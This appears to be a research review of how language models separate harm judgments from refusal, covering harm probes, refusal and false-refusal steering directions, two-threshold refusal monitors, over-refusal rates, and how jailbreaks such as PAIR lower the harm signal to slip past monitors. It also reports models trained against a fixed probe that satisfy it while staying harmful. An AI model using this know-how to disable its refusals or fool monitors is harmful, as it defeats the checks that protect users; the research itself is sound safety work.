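| Harmful request | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Harmless request | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

If the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents refusal, subtracting the activations for answered harmless requests from those for refused harmful ones gives (1, 1), which mixes harm and refusal. Subtracting the same activations from those for refused harmless requests gives (0, 1), which is refusal alone. Separating the two therefore requires requests the model handled wrongly, such as harmless ones it refused.

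### Reading the model at two tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model becomes much less likely to refuse harmful requests if the template tokens after the user's text are missing. The whole request is already available at its last token, so removing the template tokens removes no information about the request. Part of the decision to refuse must therefore form at the template tokens.

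They compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. All the requests were plain ones, with no jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer). The procedure had three steps:

1. Take the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless requests that it answered, and treat each group as a cluster.
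2. Collect the mistakes, which are harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered.
3. Measure, layer by layer, which cluster each kind of mistake lies closer to.

| Mistake | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | closer to answered harmless requests | closer to refused harmful requests |
| Harmful but answered | closer to refused harmful requests | closer to answered harmless requests |

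Activations at the end of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the chat template group by whether the model is about to refuse. A harm probe at the end of the request would therefore tend to give wrongly refused requests low scores, which is needed to correct those refusals.

It matters a great deal which token a probe reads. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers the neighbouring tokens, and only the activations at the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model. A probe that reads one or two tokens later may pick up the decision to refuse instead of the judgment of harm. Probes that average over all the tokens, as the best ones in McKenzie and colleagues' tests did, may blend the two signals.

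Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the clusters at the end of the template. The activations there might still be grouped by harm, with wrongly refused requests lying near harmful ones because the model misjudged them as harmful. The researchers couldn't test this from the clusters alone, so they turned to steering.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. The cosine between them, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles, was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

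Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse it, so ordinary steering can't show whether their effects differ. The harmfulness direction may make the model see the request as harmful, while the refusal direction may cause a refusal without changing how the model sees the request. To distinguish these cases, the reply inversion test uses a question that the model should answer "yes" if it judges the request harmful. The researchers told the model what the user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

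| What the user wants | No steering | Steering by harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

When the researchers add the harmfulness direction, the model answers that making a cake could cause harm. A direction that only triggered refusals would have left the answer at "No". The bomb question is better evidence about the refusal direction, because the model already answered "No" about the cake. When the researchers push the model towards refusal, it answers that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm, which is the opposite of what a direction representing harm should do.

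One reader of the team's online summary objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, because a model that really refused would decline to answer the question at all. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the reader argued, the direction may not control refusal. The team replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce words that express refusal in the context, and that this may be shallower than a true refusal. Asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the team expected a mixture of responses, in which the model might ignore the question and decline or might still say something like "No".

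Evidence from a different kind of refusal supports the shallow reading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied factual questions that small models either decline to answer or answer wrongly with confidence. In Qwen3 1.7B, steering the model along a refusal direction made most of the wrong answers begin with a refusal phrase, but only about a third became full refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same phrase, without steering its activations, produced full refusals at the same rate. The direction seems to affect how the reply begins more than whether the model ends up refusing.

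The objection is fair but concerns the refusal direction. A probe that corrects refusals depends on the harmfulness direction, and the "Certainly" answer for the cake is unaffected.

That part of the result has only partly replicated. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the steering, and the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. Any large enough push can disturb a model's answers, so a further run on Llama compared the direction with random directions of the same size. In that run, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and moved them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence therefore holds for Qwen but is doubtful for Llama 3.1 8B.

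### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the clusters to build a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful or harmless according to the cluster its activations fall into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's guard model, on requests that the underlying models had handled wrongly. Of the harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard classified 17.8% correctly.

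Zhao and colleagues also tested both on harmless requests that the models had refused, and report that Latent Guard was particularly good at recognising these. This is the most direct evidence that an internal reading of harm can contradict a model's refusal. But a classifier that labelled everything harmless would get all of these requests right, so the result is meaningful only alongside the results for harmful requests that the models had answered, which the same comparison includes. The study measured how accurately Latent Guard labels requests, but did not use it to overturn refusals and check what the model then wrote.

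The researchers also retrained models to accept harmful instructions, as an attacker might. This changed the models' refusals but left the harm signal largely the same, which is further evidence that a model's judgment of harm is separate from its decision to refuse.

### How far apart the directions are

Directions that have the same effect can be far apart, so a cosine of 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions is not strong evidence that harm and refusal are different things. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3 1.7B by different methods, and pushing the model's activations along any of them turned most wrong answers into refusal openings. The angles between these three directions ranged from 50 to 81 degrees, and a cosine of 0.1 is an angle of about 84 degrees.

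The cosine also depends on which requests and tokens are used to compute each direction. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at a later token. Another comparison in the paper gives 0.98, but Reblitz-Richardson discounts this figure because both directions came from overlapping sets of requests. The data in Arditi and colleagues' experiment have the same problem.

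The overlap between harm and refusal also varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the harm and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It peaked around layer 12 of 32, where harm and refusal shared a single direction, and fell through the later layers until the two were nearly at right angles at layer 27. The researchers found separate directions in all five model families they tested.

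A probe's designer therefore has to consider how well each layer separates the model's judgment of harm from its decision to refuse. The layer that best distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones might be one where the two coincide. McKenzie and colleagues' probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, which is at about the same relative depth as layer 12 of 32. The two models may not be organised alike, but the comparison shows that a good layer for detecting harmful requests may be a poor one for correcting refusals.

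Developers may also remove the separation on purpose. Chua and colleagues consider it a weakness because a jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal high. They trained models to raise both signals on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. The success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level, and unwarranted refusals also fell slightly. But the harm and refusal directions became very similar in the trained layers, so if such a model still refuses a harmless request, its harm score is more likely to be high too.

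### When the harm signal itself is wrong

Even if a model represents harm and refusal along separate directions, the two can share mistakes, because refusal may depend on the harm signal. If the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, both the signal and the refusal can be wrong. A harm probe can help correct an unwarranted refusal when the error arises between the harm signal and the decision to refuse, but not when the signal itself is wrong.

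Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusals depend on in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, by swapping parts of the model's activations within 42 pairs of matched requests to see which parts changed the refusal signal. OLMo's refusals depended mostly on harm. Its judgments of right and wrong drew on a much wider set of moral features, which had little effect on its refusals. OLMo may therefore refuse a harmless request because its harm signal is wrong, and a probe of that signal would make the same mistake.

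In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refusals depended on broad moral content and were harder to separate from the model's other judgments. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, but lowered OLMo's only from 75% to 73%. A harm probe could in principle detect when Llama refuses for moral reasons that have little to do with harm, but nobody has shown that such reasons are a common cause of its unwarranted refusals.

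In *ProSafePrune*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on clearly safe and clearly harmful instructions, then applied them to harmless requests that sound harmful, at layers throughout Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the early layers of both models, the probes rated these requests as harmful because they share words with harmful ones. In the middle layers, the harm ratings fell as the models processed the meaning of the whole sentence. In the deeper layers, the ratings stayed low in Llama 3 but rose again in Llama 2.

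That difference matches how the models behave. Llama 2 refused 38.5% of the harmless requests in one test set, and Llama 3 refused 10.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that seemingly harmful requests project onto both the harmful and the harmless side of the activations, and that some safety training amplifies the harmful part. When they pruned the responsible weights, a method similar to steering, both the harm readings and the refusals fell, so the readings probably contributed to the refusals.

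This appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that wrongly refused requests lie on the harmless side in Llama 2 as well. Both findings can be right, because the two groups took different measurements. Chen and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a request, including the alarming words, while Zhao and colleagues read only the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole request. If both are right, a probe could correct Llama 2's unwarranted refusals by reading the middle layers or the end of the request, but one that averages over tokens in a deep layer would often classify the wrongly refused requests as harmful.

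The harm signal can also be low for harmful requests. Chua and colleagues found that successful attacks by PAIR, a method that rewrites a harmful request until a model accepts it, lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active. The same pattern should identify an unwarranted refusal, so the two signals alone can't distinguish a researcher's innocent question from a well-disguised attack.

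### Refusals that depend on the task

In many other unwarranted refusals, a model declines to translate a sentence or judge its tone because the sentence is alarming. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies such cases in Llama 3.1 8B, using requests such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" It counts a refusal as unwarranted whenever the task is legitimate, whatever text the task applies to. Some policies would treat some of the texts differently, but identifying the tone of a threat doesn't help anyone carry it out.

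They computed one direction from warranted refusals and another from unwarranted ones, in both cases subtracting the mean activation for answered harmless requests. At layer 17 the cosine between the two directions was 0.41, an angle of about 66 degrees. The directions overlap, but a monitor for one will respond only weakly to the other.

Unwarranted refusals also had no single direction of their own. Activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by task, so translation requests lay near each other whether or not the model refused them. Within each group, refused requests differed only slightly from answered ones, and the direction of that difference varied with the task. Maskey and colleagues needed substantially more independent directions to account for 80% of the variation in unwarranted refusals than in warranted ones. When they removed the general refusal direction, warranted refusals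 fell further (from 65% to 20%) than unwarranted ones (from 55% to 25%).

They then trained probes to make three distinctions. Probes that identified the task were 80% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate by the sixth. Probes that told unwarranted refusals from answered requests improved gradually and did best in the middle layers. Probes that told unwarranted refusals from warranted ones were almost perfect from the first layer.

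Maskey and colleagues rightly distrust that last result, because the first layer has hardly begun to process a sentence. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and used different words, so a probe could succeed by recognising the dataset. They therefore consider probing alone insufficient, and also intervened by replacing the output of single attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, with the output from a request the model had answered. Even the most effective replacements turned only 3 of 49 unwarranted refusals into answers, which suggests that many parts of the model contribute to the decision.

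The study is small, and its main analysis rests on 48 unwarranted refusals in one model, all from translation and sentiment analysis. The grouping by task also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Both of the study's directions come from refusals and neither isolates harm, so it doesn't show that harm and refusal are one signal. But given its results, it is risky to train a probe on plain questions and expect its scores to hold for translations, where the text can be alarming even when the task is harmless.

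### Good predictions and what causes them

A probe can predict harm well from information the model doesn't use, because its training rewards any pattern that correlates with the labels. That pattern may be a real judgment of harm or a habit of phrasing in the dataset that the model represents but doesn't use. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) separates these possibilities by using one direction in two ways. The direction's score shows whether harm is readable from the activations, and adding or removing the direction shows whether it changes refusals.

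In *SafeDepth* (2026), which varies how much computation a model performs for each token, the model's activations indicated whether a prompt was harmful but did not determine whether the model refused. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet changing a single later step of the computation could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, even when the probe had rated the prompt as strongly harmful. The distinction between what a probe can detect and what drives a model's behavior also led *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* to withdraw a claim about models' internals, because the probe provided only correlations to support it.

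A probe used to correct refusals doesn't strictly need to read the information the model uses when it decides to refuse. Reading information the model ignored can even be an advantage, because the probe could then detect something the refusal didn't reflect. The probe must classify requests correctly when the model misjudges them. The more serious danger is that it reacts to the same alarming words as the model and so makes the same mistakes.

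To test whether a probe gains anything from the activations, researchers compare it with a simple classifier trained only on word counts, using the same requests for both. If the two do equally well, there is no evidence that the activations contributed. Kazei scores every probe by its margin over the strongest of four baselines that use only the prompt's words. For predicting whether a small model would decline a factual question or answer it wrongly, the margin was 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, 7.4 in Qwen3 1.7B, and too small to distinguish from chance variation in Llama 3.2 3B.

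*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to harm probes. The probes read the last token in the last layer and were at least 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the requests but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these harmless requests. Accuracy largely recovered when GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, so the probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets.

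On XSTest's safe questions, including the one about the Python process, these probes had false positive rates of 40% to 80%. If a deployer used one to review refusals, it would classify many of the wrongly refused requests as harmful. Much of the problem comes from the training data, which paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions and contained few or no hard negatives, which are harmless requests that sound harmful. The probes could therefore separate the two classes in training by their wording alone.

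Tests with closely matched requests give a better result. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used versions of XSTest prompts in which the safe and unsafe requests had the same sentence structure and similar wording. A probe limited to surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A harm probe on Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture from most chatbots, still separated the safe requests from the unsafe ones. The model's activations must therefore have contained some information about the requests' meaning.

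*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measured how far this advantage extends. It trained a text-only classifier and probes for four model families on XSTest, then tested them all on OR-Bench as well.

| AUROC | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier that sees only the text | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probes, lowest to highest of four families | 0.878–0.931 | 0.669–0.840 |

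On XSTest, the probes clearly outperformed the text classifier, with an average lead of 0.15 to 0.20 in every family. On OR-Bench, the lead ranged from 0.03 in the weakest family to 0.20 in the strongest. At their default threshold, the probes flagged roughly a third of OR-Bench's harmless requests. Missed harmful requests were a bigger problem. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful ones in OR-Bench, because OR-Bench's harmful prompts scored lower as a group. A low harm score on an unfamiliar kind of request is therefore weak evidence that a refusal was wrong.

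### Where the premise holds

The evidence that models judge harm separately from deciding to refuse is strongest in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, for probes at the last token of short, plainly worded requests that contain an alarming word. Steering experiments add causal evidence in Qwen models, but not yet in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of this work is in English, the language in which *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found the clearest separation between harmful and harmless requests.

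The premise is doubtful when the model is asked to do an ordinary task on alarming text, at least if the same probe is used for every task. It is also doubtful for seemingly harmful requests that differ in style from the probe's training data. It fails when a harmful request is disguised well enough to lower the harm signal.

Reasoning models write out an analysis before they answer, and changing that analysis can change whether they refuse. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument into GPT-OSS 20B's analysis that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. An argument in the opposite direction made it answer 6 of 10 harmful requests that it normally refused. These rates are rough because there were so few cases. The harm signal at the end of the request, before the analysis begins, may therefore be right even when the reasoning goes wrong. That would be a reason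 to use a probe, but nobody has yet tested this on unwarranted refusals that the model makes without an inserted argument.

None of these experiments involved the closed models behind Claude or ChatGPT. In those systems, separate classifiers can cause most of the refusals, as they did in Saebo and colleagues' cybersecurity test. A harm probe on the main model could then give a different result from the classifier even if the model's own harm and refusal signals were the same.

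A company with access to its model's activations can test the premise directly. It would collect requests that the model refused, have reviewers judge each one against the policy, and compute the probe's AUROC on those requests alone. A probe that only detected the model's refusals would score near 0.5 on this set, although it could score high over all traffic if the model was usually right. A useful probe would score well above 0.5, and above a classifier given only the text of the requests.

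## Acting when the harm score and the refusal disagree

A company whose probe passes that test still has to decide what its software should do when the probe and the model disagree. A two-sided monitor reconsiders the model's refusal if the harm score is low and blocks the model's answer if the score is high.

### A monitor with two thresholds

Many harm scores are too close to the middle to justify overruling the model, so the monitor needs two thresholds. It should lift a refusal only when the score is below the lower threshold and block an answer only when the score is above the higher one.

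| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or below the low threshold | reconsider the refusal | keep the answer |
| Score between the thresholds | keep the refusal | keep the answer |
| Score at or above the high threshold | keep the refusal | block the answer |

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, a refusal of the Python question, which scored 0.18 in the earlier example, would be reconsidered. The Minecraft question scored 0.45, so the monitor would leave the model's response unchanged, even if it was a refusal.

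Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, built a monitor of this kind for three small open models. It has five steps:

1. The model writes a response, and software checks whether the text is a refusal.
2. Fixed rules look for clear patterns in the request. A harmless pattern sets the score to 0.05 and a harmful one sets it to 0.95.
3. If no rule matches, a linear probe scores the request from the final layer's activations at the last token of the prompt.
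4. If those activations lie unusually far from the probe's training data, the monitor ignores the score and keeps the response.
5. If the score is low and the model refused, the model tries again with added safety guidance. If the score is high and the model answered, a fixed refusal replaces the answer. In every other case the response stands.

The low threshold limits how often a harmful request gets a second attempt. With 100 harmful calibration requests, the method sets this threshold just below the fifth-lowest score, so at most about 5% of new harmful requests should score below it. The high threshold similarly limits how often the monitor blocks a harmless request. Both limits hold only if new requests resemble the calibration requests, and an attacker will try to send requests that don't.

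The probes had AUROCs of 0.98 or 0.99 over the whole test set, but their performance on the requests that the model refused is more relevant here. Chang and colleagues' counts for each model and benchmark add up to 196 harmless requests refused by the three models. The monitor picked out 117 of these (60%) for a second attempt, compared with 10 of the 907 harmful requests that the models refused (1.1%). The score therefore added a good deal of information to the refusals, at least for undisguised requests. The monitor did much worse on XSTest, where it picked out only 7 of 29 wrongly refused requests.

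Finding the mistake turned out to be easier than fixing it. Qwen3 4B refused 107 of 200 harmless OR-Bench prompts, and the monitor sent 84 of those back for a second attempt. Yet the refusal rate fell only from 55% to 46%, because the model usually refused again. Blocking doesn't have this problem, since software can always replace an answer with a fixed refusal. Lifting a refusal depends on two steps:

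share of unwarranted refusals corrected = (share the monitor selects) × (share of those the model then answers)

For Qwen3 4B, the monitor found 79% of the unwarranted refusals. Retrying corrected about 24% of those it found, judging by a version of the monitor that retried refusals but never blocked answers. The monitor therefore corrected about a fifth of all unwarranted refusals.

The blocking half worked much better, raising refusals of harmful requests by 12 to 44 percentage points across nine tests. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests in four of six tests, including from 4% to 14% for Llama 3.2 3B on XSTest. A company that mainly wants fewer unwarranted refusals might do better with the retry-only version, which never changed refusals of harmful requests by more than about one percentage point.

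### The available actions

Asking the model again is one of several ways to respond when the harm score is low but the model refuses. These options differ in what the user gets and in how much damage a wrong score can do.

| Action | What the user gets | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case for review | the refusal | no help at the time; reviewers read users' requests |
| Ask the model again | perhaps an answer from the same model | the model often refuses again; a harmful request gets another try |
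| Ask a second classifier | an answer only if the classifier agrees | delay; both checks may make the same mistake |
| Use a fallback model | an answer from a less capable model | a worse answer; the fallback model may be easier to trick |
| Steer the model | an answer from the same model | weaker refusals of harmful requests, especially disguised ones |

Logging is the sensible place to start because a wrong score can't cause a harmful answer to be released. It also produces the reviewed refusals that a company needs to test its probe. However, it doesn't help the person whose request was just refused.

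A retry changes some outcomes at random, as Jordan's repeated prompts showed. This helps honest users, but it also gives attackers another chance at an answer. The second classifier only determines whether to lift the refusal, so the company still needs one of the other actions to produce an answer. Falling back to another model, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, avoids the repeated refusals if that model is more likely to answer.

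Before overriding a refusal, the monitor has to determine whether the model refused for safety or for lack of knowledge. A model may decline a harmless question because it lacks the knowledge to answer, which also produces a low harm score and a refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two kinds of refusal have separate directions in the activations, and that these directions lead models to give different reasons for refusing. A monitor that ignores this difference could override a refusal for lack of knowledge and cause the model to make up an answer.

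### Steering away from unwarranted refusals

Steering has an advantage over retrying because it acts directly on the refusal, whereas the model may refuse again on a retry. The simplest version pushes the activations away from the refusal direction. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports that this lowers refusals of harmless requests, but that stronger pushes also make the model comply with more harmful ones. Researchers have tried to avoid this either by steering harmful and harmless requests differently or by finding a direction that affects only unwarranted refusals.

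The first approach dates from 2024, when *SCANS*, by Cao, Yang and Zhao, tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, another early chat model. SCANS adds a word such as "Sure" to the end of the request and measures how the activations change. If the change is similar to the average change for known harmful requests, SCANS pushes the model towards refusal. Otherwise, it pushes the model away from refusal. In Llama 2 7B, this reduced refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 58.0% to 9.2%, and of its unsafe questions from 100% to 93.5%.

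SCANS steers every request, including those the model would have handled correctly, and this can make ordinary answers worse. Wang and colleagues, whose paper introduced the Python example, report that on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B scored 47.6% without steering, 40.5% with SCANS, and 47.2% with their own method.

That method looks for a direction specific to unwarranted refusals. Wang and colleagues first computed the usual refusal direction r from harmful and harmless requests. They then computed a false-refusal direction w by subtracting the mean activations for ordinary harmless requests from those for harmless requests that sound harmful and that the model tended to refuse. Removing w alone made the model answer many harmful requests as well, because the two directions overlap. So they subtracted from w the part that lies along r:

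w′ = w − λ (w·r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1

With λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to r. A smaller λ leaves some of their overlap, which makes the model more permissive with ambiguous requests.

The two-activation model from the previous section shows why this can work. Its first number represents harm and its second refusal, so r is (1, 1) and w is (0, 1). Subtracting w's overlap with r from w gives w′ = (−0.5, 0.5). A refused harmful request at (1, 1) has no component along w′, so removing w′ does not change it. A refused harmless request moves from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), which halves its refusal signal.

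The results for Llama 2 7B follow the same pattern:

| Direction removed | Harmful requests answered (%) | OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| Refusal direction r | 93.0 | 100 |
| False-refusal direction w | 46.1 | 100 |
| w′, at right angles to r | 3.1 | 65.6 |

The gains were smaller in the newer Llama 3 8B, which answered 47.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, up from 27.3%. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 3.1% to 6.1%. These models are several generations old, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, though later studies still use the method as a baseline.

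A developer can build the removal of w′ into the model's weights, so that it adds no computation when the model runs. But the change affects every request, whatever its harm score. It also relies on one direction fitting all unwarranted refusals, which the results of Maskey and colleagues give reason to doubt.

Reasoning models are harder to steer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that their written reasoning carries its own refusal signal and partly resists changes to the activations.

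### Methods that steer only some requests

Conditional activation steering (CAST) checks a model's activations before it intervenes. *PatchBench* (2026) describes the method as learning a condition direction from safe and unsafe prompts, then adding the refusal direction only when a request matches the condition. CAST adds missing refusals, but a monitor that lifted unwarranted ones would need the same kind of condition to decide when to intervene.

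That trigger can fail badly outside the data used to set it. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applied CAST to Llama 3.1 8B and found that it fired on many ordinary mathematics questions, and accuracy on the MATH test fell from 31.8% to 1.4%. A similar misfire in a monitor that lifts refusals would be harder to notice, because the company would see fewer refusals and might take that for success.

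SafeSwitch uses two probes. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, trained one to estimate whether a request is harmful and another to estimate whether the model will comply, then multiplied the results:

p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful) × p(comply)

If the product of the harm and compliance scores exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch replaces the model's final layer, which chooses the next word, with a version trained to write explained refusals. Han and colleagues report about 80% fewer harmful outputs. Using two probes instead of one raised F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by at least 4 points. Letting the model write a few tokens first made the compliance probe more accurate but the harm probe less accurate, which is another reason to measure harm before the answer begins.

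SafeSwitch only ever adds refusals. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, it reduced the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 93.6% to 78.8%. Its two probes could also estimate the opposite error:

p(unwarranted refusal) = (1 − p(harmful)) × (1 − p(comply))

For a request with a harm score of 0.18 and a 10% chance of compliance, the formula gives 0.82 × 0.9, or 0.74. SafeSwitch already computes everything the formula uses, but Han and colleagues used their probes only to stop unsafe answers.

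Kwon and colleagues' AltSteer method makes refusals more useful instead of lifting them. It steers when the activations align, on average across all layers, with the refusal direction. At first it pushes mainly towards refusal, then gradually shifts towards explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. With AltSteer, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, and the model answered as many safe XSTest questions as before.

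With AltSteer, the model offered alternatives three times as often, and the unsafe share of those responses rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Unsafe alternatives therefore went from about 2% of all responses to about 13%. AltSteer also doesn't distinguish wrong refusals from right ones, because it uses the refusal signal and not the harm signal, so a user with a harmless question would at best get a more polite refusal.

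### Training on activations

A developer can also train the model so that it needs no correction while it runs. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that fixed steering shifts every request by the same amount, although some wrongly refused requests are much closer than others to the requests the model answers. When they trained a model to shift every request equally, it stopped giving coherent responses.

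To find out how much each request needed, they subtracted a growing multiple of the refusal direction until the model answered. The required multiple had a correlation of 0.63 with how far the request's activations already lay along that direction. Their method, ACTOR, therefore sets a separate target for each request:

- for a harmless request, target = a − α × (the part of a along the refusal direction)
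- for a harmful request, target = a + α × (the part of a along the refusal direction)

Here a is the request's activations and α is a constant. Training adjusts a single layer to move the activations toward these targets, so developers don't have to write example answers. Dabas and colleagues report fewer unwarranted refusals on several benchmarks and say that harmful requests are still handled properly. But a correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained, so "just enough" is an approximation. ACTOR also needs someone to label the training requests as harmful or harmless, which again raises the question of whose policy the labels follow.

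### A signal good enough to read, and one good enough to write

Logging and second checks only require a signal that a probe can use to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering also requires that changing the activations along the signal's direction changes the intended behaviour and little else.

A model can withhold an answer completely even when its activations encode it. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), researchers instructed a model to withhold an answer. A linear decoder recovered the answer from the activations every time, at the token where the model went on to refuse, but the model never gave it.

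A direction that does influence the model often changes more than the intended behavior. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction or shutdown. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 28.7% to 45.0%, although the steering was not meant to change refusals.

OPIUM is designed to remove such side effects by adjusting the steering vector so that it changes the activations for some requests and not others. To strengthen only warranted refusals, Aravindan and colleagues adjusted a refusal vector so that the model's activations would match those produced with the original vector on harmful requests and those of the unsteered model on harmless ones. They tested the adjusted vector on 318 FalseReject prompts and 320 harmful prompts.

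| | Harmless requests fully answered (%) | Harmless requests answered at least partly (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.3 | 95.3 | 32.5 |
| with refusal vector | 38.4 | 88.4 | 14.1 |
| with OPIUM | 61.3 | 94.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 56.6 | 25.3 |
| with refusal vector | 39.0 | 51.9 | 15.3 |
| with OPIUM | 41.0 | 54.1 | 20.3 |

With OPIUM, Qwen gave slightly more full answers and slightly fewer harmful answers than the unmodified model. But OPIUM reduced harmful answers by only 5 percentage points, compared with 18 for the plain refusal vector. On Llama, OPIUM kept half of the plain vector's reduction in harmful answers and recovered less than half of the lost full answers. Careful adjustment therefore improves the tradeoff between blocking harmful answers and preserving full ones, but does not remove it.

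Training a model to satisfy a probe also changes its activations, and the model can satisfy the probe without improving its behaviour. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used harm probes to train models that had no refusal mechanism. When the probe stayed fixed, training moved the models' activations across the probe's boundary, but their outputs remained largely harmful and a newly fitted probe could still detect the harm. Repeatedly refitting the probe during training substantially reduced harmful compliance.

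Similarly, if a developer rewarded a model for lowering a fixed probe's refusal score on harmless requests, the score might fall while the model went on refusing them. The developer would have to count actual refusals. Searching for stock phrases wouldn't be enough, because the models trained with refitted probes rarely refused outright. Instead, they changed the subject or treated harmful requests as if they meant something innocent.

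Ordinary training seems to damage a probe much less. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted harm probes to eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions further trained on harmless data. Many versions refused less, and some complied with most harmful requests, but the old probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in all of them. A company can therefore probably keep using its probe after a routine update, as long as nobody has trained the model against it.

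### A second target for attackers

The main objection to lifting refusals is that it gives an attacker a second way to succeed. Without the monitor, an attack works only if the model answers. With it, an attack also works if the model refuses, the rule lifts the refusal and the next attempt produces a harmful answer:

p(success) = p(answers) + p(refuses) × p(rule lifts the refusal) × p(next attempt is harmful)

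Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 10 of 100 disguised harmful requests and refuses 90. If the rule overrides a third of those refusals, and the model then gives a harmful answer in half of those cases, the attacker gets 15 more harmful answers, for a total of 25. The monitor would block few of these extra answers, because a disguise that lowers the harm score enough to override a refusal also keeps the score too low to block an answer.

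The PAIR attacks that Chua and colleagues studied had this effect on the harm signal. In the two-activation model, such a request is at (0, 1), so removing w′ halves its refusal signal too.

Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*. Most methods reduced unwarranted refusals, and the models mostly continued to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. They then combined each of 25 jailbreak texts with each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 attacks. The share of safe responses to these attacks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of method and model.

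Their results for Wang and colleagues' method on Llama 3.1 8B show how an evaluation can miss this:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Without steering (%) | With steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered | 43 | 100 |
| Safe responses to plain harmful requests | 97 | 94 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55 | 30 |

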